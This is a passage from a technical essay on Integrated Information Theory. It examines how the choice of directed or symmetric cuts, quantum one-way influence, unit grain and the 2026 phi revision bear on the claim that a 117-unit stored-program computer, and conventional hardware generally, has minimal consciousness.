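The value under the symmetric cut depends on the distance. PyPhi's null-concept rule would give 1/2, because it also counts the half of B's concept that survives the cut. Tull and Kleiner also allow experience spaces of unnormalised states. Extending total variation to such states again gives 1/2, so none of these choices makes the value zero.

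The zero does not depend on the number of states per unit either. Suppose each unit has k states, with any two at distance 1. The directed cut still changes nothing, so Φ remains zero. Under the symmetric cut, B's φ is 1 − 1/k and Φ is (1 − 1/k)², which is 4/9 for three-state units. The zero requires a cut that can remove influence in one direction without removing it in the other.

The cut from the quantum section only partly meets this requirement, because it also erases a part's influence on itself. The chain scores zero under this cut because its last bit influences nothing, not even itself.

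Under symmetric cuts, a longer chain has the same Φ but no definite major complex. With four bits, the whole chain and both runs of three neighbouring bits all score 1/4, so the definition gives the amount of consciousness but doesn't determine which bits have it.

The same result holds in the quantum theory of Zanardi and colleagues, which uses symmetric cuts. Suppose three qubits are in a line. At every step, a random qubit enters at one end, each state moves along one place, and the last state leaves the system. When all three are in state |1⟩, Zanardi and colleagues' distance also gives a Φ of 1/4, whereas the cut in *The Mathematical Structure* gives zero. The two published descriptions of quantum IIT therefore give different answers on whether this feed-forward system is conscious.

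The choice of cut also affects the argument that an unconscious feed-forward circuit could match any behaviour of a conscious system. Under symmetric cuts, the matching feed-forward circuit may have positive Φ, so the argument no longer holds.

### One-way influence in quantum systems

A classical system can be reversible even when influence runs in only one direction. Running the classical CNOT gate twice restores the original state, but *Causal structure in the presence of sectorial constraints* (2022) notes that the gate carries signals only from control to target. A directed cut from target to control changes nothing, so the pair scores zero in IIT 3.0.

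The quantum CNOT does carry influence from target to control, since the qubits exchange roles in the Hadamard basis. *How much is a quantum controller controlled by the controlled system?* (Janzing and Decker, 2007) points out that the gate can transmit one classical bit in either direction if the receiving qubit starts in a suitable state.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose a unitary operation U acts on two systems, A and B, where A has finite dimension and no operation on B beforehand can affect a later measurement on A. Then U is a product W ⊗ Y, where W acts only on A and Y only on B. Neither system influences the other under such a product, so one-way influence is impossible.

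Beckman, Gottesman and colleagues, in *Causal and localizable quantum operations*, proved the theorem by showing how each party could signal to the other whenever U is not a product. Janzing and Decker give a shorter algebraic proof, which runs as follows:

1. Let X be a quantity that someone measures on A after the step. Expressed in terms of the state before the step, it is U†(X ⊗ 1)U. If no operation on B can affect the result, this operator commutes with every operator on B, meaning that their order makes no difference.
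2. Only operators that act on A alone commute with every operator on B. Hence U†(X ⊗ 1)U = X′ ⊗ 1 for some operator X′ on A.
3. The rule that turns X into X′ preserves sums, products and adjoints, and it never turns two different operators into the same one. In finite dimension, every such rule has the form X′ = W†XW, where W is a unitary on A.
4. It follows that U(W† ⊗ 1) commutes with every operator on A. It therefore acts only on B and equals 1 ⊗ Y for some Y. Multiplying by W ⊗ 1 gives U = W ⊗ Y.

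The theorem extends to more than two parts. If influence between the parts of a closed quantum system ran only from earlier parts to later ones, the first part would split off as a separate factor, then the next, and so on until no interaction was left. One-way influence across a boundary therefore cannot be the reason that a closed quantum system with a fixed, finite division scores zero.

That removes one reason for Φ to be zero, but it isn't enough to make Φ positive. For example, a quantum CNOT can have its control in state |0⟩ and its target in |+⟩. The control stays in |0⟩. A flip doesn't change |+⟩, so the target stays in |+⟩ whatever the control's state. A symmetric cut gives each qubit a random partner, and each still keeps its state. Every repertoire is the same before and after the cut, so Φ is zero even though the gate is not a product. The theorem covers all possible states of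 A and B, but IIT uses only the present state and noise.

The theorem also requires A and B to make up the whole system. In *Locality and information transfer in quantum operations*, Schumacher and Westmoreland add a third system, C, that can interact with both. They prove that if B cannot influence A, the whole operation can be split into two steps, in which A first interacts with C and then C interacts with B. Influence can pass from A to B through C, but not from B to A during the same operation. If C is trivial, the two steps reduce to the product W ⊗ Y.

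*Quantifying Causal Influence in Quantum Mechanics* (Escolà Farràs and Braun, 2021) gives a simple example in which A's state moves to B, B's to C and C's to A. During this step, A influences B but B does not influence A. The three form a ring, which has a positive Φ in Zanardi and colleagues' theory. But when Kleiner and Tull test A and B as a subsystem, they hold C in its present state, which leaves a two-qubit chain with one-way influence. A subsystem of a closed quantum system can therefore be feed-forward even though the whole system cannot.

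Infinite systems are another exception. Janzing and Decker describe an infinite line of qubits, all but finitely many in their lower state, in which every state moves one place to the right at each step. The left half of the line, A, passes a state to the right half, B, but A's next state depends only on A. The proof fails at its third step because, in infinite dimension, a rule can keep all operators distinct without having the form W†XW. The theorem therefore does not automatically cover quantum fields.

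Even where the theorem applies, the influence in one direction can be very weak. Janzing and Decker show that a unitary gate on two qubits has the same capacity to transmit classical information in both directions. For larger systems, however, the capacity in one direction can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the capacity in the other.

Even for the CNOT, the comparison depends on the measure. Escolà Farràs and Braun average over the receiving qubit's initial states and find that the control influences the target more strongly than the target influences the control. *Disentangling signalling and causal influence* (2025) uses a different measure, which gives the CNOT the maximum causal influence, equal to that of a gate that swaps two qubits. The theorem guarantees only that the influence is nonzero in both directions.

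### The case for directed cuts

Directed cuts implement the requirement that every part of a system both affect the rest and be affected by it. Tononi and Koch base this requirement on what a system is from its own perspective, while *System Integrated Information* derives it by combining the postulates of existence (a system must have both causes and effects) and integration.

The defence is persuasive for the chain. Nothing in the chain can affect A, and C affects nothing in it. If A counts as an outside source and C as an outside recipient, B has neither a cause nor an effect inside the system. The chain scores 1/4 only because, under the symmetric cut, A and C count as members. Directed cuts also match the rule for single mechanisms, which need both a cause and an effect to have a concept.

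But the postulates lead to this conclusion less directly than the defence suggests. The chain as a whole acts on itself, since its present state constrains both its next state and its previous one. For each partition, Albantakis and colleagues take the smaller of the losses on the cause and effect sides, so a system lacking either scores zero. This rule does not exclude the chain. If IIT 4.0 allowed only partitions that cut both directions, the whole chain would have a φₛ of 1/2 ibit, with equal losses on the two sides. The chain scores zero because of the stronger requirement that every *part* have influence in both directions.

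The axiom of integration, that an experience comes as one whole, doesn't involve direction. Someone could reasonably call a system one whole if every way of separating it into two independent halves changes it. Symmetric cuts express this criterion, and the chain meets it. IIT's proponents have a coherent reason to require more, but that reason comes from their account of physical existence, not from the unity of experience alone.

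The demand is that every part of a network both affects and is affected by the rest, which happens exactly when the network has no one-way boundary. A feed-forward system always has such a boundary, so anyone who accepts the demand has excluded feed-forward systems before calculating anything. This is no reason to reject the demand, but it means the score of zero cannot count as independent support for the theory.

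Suppose we add feedback to the chain by making A match C's previous state with probability (1 + ε)/2, instead of being a coin toss. At ε = 0 this is the original chain, and at ε = 1 it is a ring in which each element perfectly copies the previous one. With directed cuts, Kleiner and Tull's version of IIT 3.0 gives Φ = ε²/2, so very weak feedback produces a very small Φ. The cut that makes the least difference removes the feedback link, which leaves A without its cause and C without its effect. Each loss contributes ε²/4.

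In IIT 4.0, by contrast, any feedback makes φₛ positive for the three bits together, while every smaller group still scores zero, so the whole chain becomes a complex. Φ then adds up the distinctions and relations inside it, including B's distinction, which is worth 1 ibit however weak the feedback is. As ε shrinks towards zero, φₛ shrinks too, but Φ approaches 1 ibit and drops to zero only when the link disappears.

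## Applying the definition to a physical computer

IIT assigns zero integrated information to feed-forward circuits, but an ordinary computer contains loops, so this result does not show that the computer is unconscious. IIT's proponents instead rely on an analysis of a small stored-program computer that Findlay and colleagues designed for the purpose. The implications for real hardware depend on which units, time step and cuts one accepts.

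### A computer of 117 units

The study compares a *target* system with a computer that simulates it. The target has four binary units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117, and Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how they work together:

- Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation.
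- Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table. For four deterministic binary units, this table has 16 rows of four bits.
- A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state.
- Buffer units store the next state until a clock allows the data registers to change.

The data registers stay the same during each eight-update round and then move to the target's next state, so the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

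IIT gives very different results for the four target units and the computer. The target units form a single complex, with a Φ that Marshall and colleagues call high for its size. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. IIT does not add these values, because each complex would have a separate experience. The results were similar in the computer's other states.

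The computer's complexes also remained small and simple when it simulated a different function. The second target system followed Rule 110, under which each unit's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. This system's causal structure differed substantially from that of the first target.

Marshall and colleagues argue that the design could be enlarged to simulate any system to any precision and would still fragment. This is an argument in principle, since a table for n units needs n × 2ⁿ bits, or about 32 billion for 30 units. A real machine that simulated a brain would calculate each neuron's next state from a formula, which would require different circuits.

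Even 117 units have about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, each of which is a candidate complex. Albantakis (2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for very small networks. The computer could be analyzed because many influences pass through a few units, and these bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues do not expect such shortcuts for neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of neurons.

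The study uses IIT 4.0, which Kleiner and Tull's definition does not cover. It also fixes several inputs that their definition leaves to the theorist.

| Input | Findlay and colleagues' choice | What the general definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 117 logic elements with two states each | A finite number of subsystems |
| Dynamics | All units update together in discrete steps | A repertoire for every mechanism and purview |
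| Surroundings | Units outside a candidate serve as background conditions | Some set of subsystems for each state |
| Cuts | Directed | Any cut that produces another system in the class |
| Comparison | Intrinsic difference | Almost any distance |
| Grain | Single logic elements, then coarser units that meet IIT's criteria | Nothing |

No one seems to have computed Φ for a computer under any generalised IIT, including Kleiner and Tull's version of IIT 3.0. Based on the running time Mayner and colleagues give for PyPhi, a direct calculation for 117 binary units would take roughly 10²⁰⁴ steps.

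### What a clock does to the whole

Bottlenecks help explain why the computer splits where it does, but an ordinary clock is enough to explain why the whole computer has zero integrated information. Suppose bit K flips at every step and bit D flips whenever K is 1. Together they count from 0 to 3. Engineers call D a frequency divider because it changes half as often as K. Findlay and colleagues' computer contains several such parts.

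K influences D, but D does not influence K, so a directed cut from D to K changes nothing and the pair scores zero. But each bit influences itself, and under the 2023 formula each is a complex with a φₛ of 1 ibit. Like the computer, the counter therefore scores zero as a whole but contains minimal complexes.

The result is no longer zero under symmetric cuts. If both bits are currently 1, only K and D together determine D's next state, so the pair has a concept with a φ of 1/2. A symmetric cut makes D random and destroys this concept. With the repertoires and distance of IIT 3.0, the cut moves the Q-shape by at least 1/2, however one breaks the ties. These values come from applying the definitions by hand. A clock that receives no input from the rest of a machine therefore guarantees a zero only if the theory allows directed cuts. The score of the 117 units under symmetric cuts is unknown.

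### Four registers and eight updates

The more serious problem for the verdict arises when the same computer is observed in less detail. If an engineer records only the four data registers, once every eight updates, with the program loaded and the clock at the start of a cycle, these four bits have the same transition table as the target.

Given this table and the division into four units, Kleiner and Tull's algorithm returns the same Φ and the same experience for the computer as for the target, because the inputs are the same. The contrast between the two systems then depends entirely on whether this coarse description of the computer is legitimate.

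The general definition has no rule for choosing the time step or the units, and Φ can depend on both. When the two bits that copy each other are described one step at a time, each takes the other's state, and Φ is 1/2. When they are described two steps at a time, each returns to its own earlier state, so the bits do not interact and Φ is zero. Three steps give 1/2 again, and four give zero. Treated as a single unit with four states, the pair cannot be cut, so Φ is zero for any length of time step.

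Each of these descriptions can belong to a system class. Kleiner and Tull's algorithm selects the most integrated subsystem of a given system, but it treats two descriptions of one circuit as two unrelated systems. A theorist could list coarser descriptions among a system's subsystems, so that the search for the major complex covers them too, but would still have to decide which ones to list. The distances would also have to be comparable across grains, which the definition does not guarantee.

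### Which coarse units count

IIT's own rule is to choose the grain with the highest φₛ. Without restrictions, this rule might well select the four registers, since the target they match is highly integrated. *Intrinsic units*, by Marshall and colleagues, provides the reason for rejecting them by setting out which coarse units a complex may have.

The analysis starts from *micro units*, the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe. A *macro unit* combines several micro units, several updates, or both, and a function assigns it a state based on the recent states of its constituents. One complex may contain units of different grains.

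Both kinds of unit must have exactly two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that a unit with three states would need an internal mechanism to tell them apart, and that this mechanism's causal power would be inside the unit, where no cut between units could affect it. This requirement excludes the multi-valued units that Kleiner and Tull's version of IIT 3.0 allows, although an experimenter may still describe a system with such units.

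A macro unit must also be *maximally irreducible within*, meaning that it has a higher φₛ than any system one could build from its parts. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with a square of four noisy units, each strongly linked to its horizontal neighbour. Without vertical links, each unit has a φₛ of 0.024 and each vertical pair has zero, so a vertical pair cannot serve as a macro unit. Very weak vertical links raise the pair's φₛ to 0.005, which is still too low. The pair qualifies only when the vertical links are strong. A macro unit does not need a higher φₛ than larger systems, because it is only a building block and does not have an experience of its own.

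The most important rule for the computer forbids counting the same causal power twice. Over several updates, one macro unit can influence another through units that belong to neither. Each of these intermediate units may serve only one macro unit, and noise replaces any input it receives from the others.

The computer's registers influence one another through the multiplexer. If one of the multiplexer's gates serves P′, noise replaces the inputs that gate receives from Q′, R′ and S′, so the gate can no longer pass on their influence. Moving the gate inside P′ does not help, since a constituent of one macro unit may not carry influence for another. The registers therefore lose much of their influence on each other, and their table no longer matches the target's. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness* concludes that the computer fails at coarse grains because its intrinsic units do not correspond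 to the parts that perform the function and because its bottlenecks prevent a complex with high Φ.

There is a good case for the ban, because if four registers share one multiplexer, it is misleading to credit each of them with the multiplexer's full causal power. But the ban is a substantive addition to the theory, and Kleiner and Tull's definition alone gives no reason to impose it. Without the ban, the coarse description of the computer would be as integrated as the target.

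Applying the rules to real hardware would also require an enormous search. Marshall and colleagues give the number of ways to define a macro unit from m binary constituents over t updates as

2^(2^(t × m)) − 2.

There are 14 ways to define a macro unit from two units over one update, and 65,534 ways from two units over two updates. For four units over eight updates, the number has more than a billion digits. Building macro units in stages reduces the search because each stage limits the choices at the next.

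### Why reliable parts score low

In April 2026, *Intrinsic cause-effect power* introduced a new version of φₛ, under which a system must leave itself alternatives as well as specify one of them. The paper measures the alternatives on the effect side by

−log₂ p(s′ | s),

where s is the present state and s′ is the next state that the system specifies. There is a similar term for causes, and φₛ cannot exceed either of them. If the next state is certain, p is 1 and φₛ is zero.

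A bit that always keeps its state scores 1 ibit under the 2023 formula but zero under the new one. Under the new formula, a bit's score peaks at 0.427, when it keeps its state with a probability of 0.744. Findlay and colleagues' target and computer both appear to be deterministic. If they are, both now score zero at the grain of single units, so their scores no longer differ there.

The contrast could return if the units were noisy, and Marshall and colleagues propose adding randomness to both systems in future tests. It could also return at a coarser grain. Many microscopic arrangements can count as the same macro state, so the next macro state may be uncertain even if the microscopic dynamics are almost deterministic.

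For real chips, the new formula puts a very low upper bound on φₛ at the grain of logic gates. Suppose a chip has a billion gates, each of which fails independently once in 10¹⁵ updates. The probability that every gate works as designed in a given update is about 0.999999, so φₛ for the whole chip cannot exceed about 0.0000014 ibits. As support for the verdict on computers, this bound has two weaknesses.

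A low φₛ does not imply a low Φ, as the three-bit chain with very weak feedback showed. The ceiling is also roughly proportional to the number of gates, so it is lowest for the smallest groups. A slightly noisy version of the 117-unit computer might therefore divide differently from the original, but checking this would require a new calculation.

The revision can also change which grain has the highest φₛ. *Intrinsic units* includes a pair of noisy AND-like gates that switch on with a probability of 0.05 when both are off. Under the older φₛ, the pair has a higher value as one macro unit than as two micro units. Under the new φₛ, the macro unit has the higher value only if that probability is above 0.096, so at 0.05 the two micro units have the higher value.

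### Beneath the gates

A logic gate in a real computer consists of transistors, which consist of smaller parts, so it is not a micro unit. Barrett and colleagues object that IIT's toy models implicitly assume indivisible components. IIT's search for the right grain starts from the finest units, so a full analysis of a chip would have to start at a scale far smaller than its gates, where quantum theory applies.

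An isolated quantum system evolves reversibly, but an AND gate does not, since three of its four possible inputs produce a 0. To build AND from reversible parts, one needs an additional qubit. The usual choice is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits or qubits:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b)).

If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b. The third qubit is an *ancilla*, a helper that has to start in a known state.

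The ancilla is part of the physical system, and including it changes which mechanisms have effects. Suppose a and b are 1 and the ancilla c is 0. In an ordinary AND gate, a and b together make the output 1, with a φ of 1/2 in IIT 3.0. When the algorithm tests the same two inputs in a Toffoli gate, it randomises everything outside the mechanism, including c. This makes the third output random whatever a and b are, so their φ over that output falls to zero. In the Toffoli gate, only a, b and c together have the effect, again with a φ of 1/2.

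The possible causes also change. Any of three input pairs could have made an AND gate output 0, whereas the three outputs of a Toffoli gate together determine its inputs.

One could instead leave the ancilla out of the system and hold it at 0 as a background condition, which restores the effect of a and b. This works for only one step, because the ancilla then holds the result. A gate in a loop therefore needs a fresh ancilla from outside for each AND, or something outside to reset the old one. A silicon gate has no separate ancilla, but the distinctions it erases between inputs end up in its surroundings, largely as heat. A complete description would have to include those surroundings or justify leaving them out.

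Loops raise a further question because Φ applies to units that persist from one step to the next. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* gives a way to calculate φ for any set of inputs and outputs, including those of a gate whose outputs are different objects from its inputs. Its full analysis, however, assumes a dynamical system of interacting units.

In the Toffoli gate, the value of a AND b appears on the third qubit. To make it the next value of a, one can physically swap the third qubit with the one holding a, or relabel them. Relabelling replaces the unit if a unit is a particular particle, but if a unit is a place in the circuit, it persists and receives its contents from elsewhere. This choice of unit can determine whether a system is integrated, as it did for the two photons in crossed cables. Ordinary memory cells seem to be better described as places, since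 a cell remains while electrons move in and out of it. But it is unclear whether this description also suits qubits, or whether IIT's postulates require it.

### What the verdict rests on

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports Tononi and Koch's hypothesis that a digital computer has a very low Φ because each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest. This argument does not involve a detailed model.

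Sparse connections do not guarantee a low Φ, however. Barrett and colleagues discuss grids of logic gates in which each gate connects only to its nearest neighbours. Under IIT, the Φ of such a grid keeps rising as the grid grows, even if every gate is inactive. (They argue that the grid's experience would still be minimal in other respects, because the experience would never change and would consist only of empty space.) A computer's Φ therefore depends on how its parts are arranged as well as on how many connections each part has.

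The other supports differ in how much of IIT they require.

| Support for the verdict | Scope | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A system scores zero if some cut changes nothing | Any generalised IIT | Every element is at distance zero from itself |
| Systems with the same behaviour can differ in Φ | Any generalised IIT permits this | The chosen repertoires distinguish the systems |
| A clock that receives nothing back gives the whole computer a zero | Directed structure | The theory allows directed cuts |
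| One-way influence separates the parts of a machine | Classical structure, or an open quantum system | The parts do not form a closed, finite quantum system |
| The computer splits into 24 small complexes | Chosen grain | Logic elements are the units, and the 2023 φₛ applies |
| The four registers do not copy the target's structure | Chosen grain | Macro units may not share intermediate units |
| Reliable hardware has a φₛ near zero | Chosen grain | Gates are the units, and the 2026 φₛ applies |

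The two general arguments support no conclusion about a computer until someone describes one. The first requires a cut that leaves the machine unchanged. The second allows a difference between systems that behave alike but does not require one. A theorist could assign the same repertoires to all machines with the same behaviour, for example by using one standard machine's repertoires for all of them. The resulting generalised IIT would agree with functionalism.

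IIT's proponents hold that the verdict follows from the causal structure of the hardware, whatever program it runs. They limit this verdict to conventional designs and leave open whether neuromorphic or quantum computers could have a high Φ. Albantakis calls the stored-program computer a toy model and argues that researchers can generalise from small examples to larger systems, as they do in other sciences. If IIT 4.0 and its rules for units are correct, a single example is enough to show that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience.

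The claim that no conventional computer has more than minimal consciousness further requires that the same fragmentation occur in actual chips, at whatever grain has the highest φₛ. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has run the algorithm on a realistic model of any physical system. They also distinguish an approximation, which has a known limit on its error, from a proxy, which only shares some properties with the quantity of interest. By this standard, the 117-unit model is not an approximation to a real computer, because no one has shown how far its Φ values could differ from those of the physical machine.

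Barrett and colleagues also argue that IIT divides all matter, without gaps, into conscious patches, most of which have almost no content. On this reading, every computer contains some consciousness, and the important question is how rich its richest patch is. The same uncertainty applies to the brain, since the contrast between a conscious brain and a nearly unconscious computer relies on small models of both.
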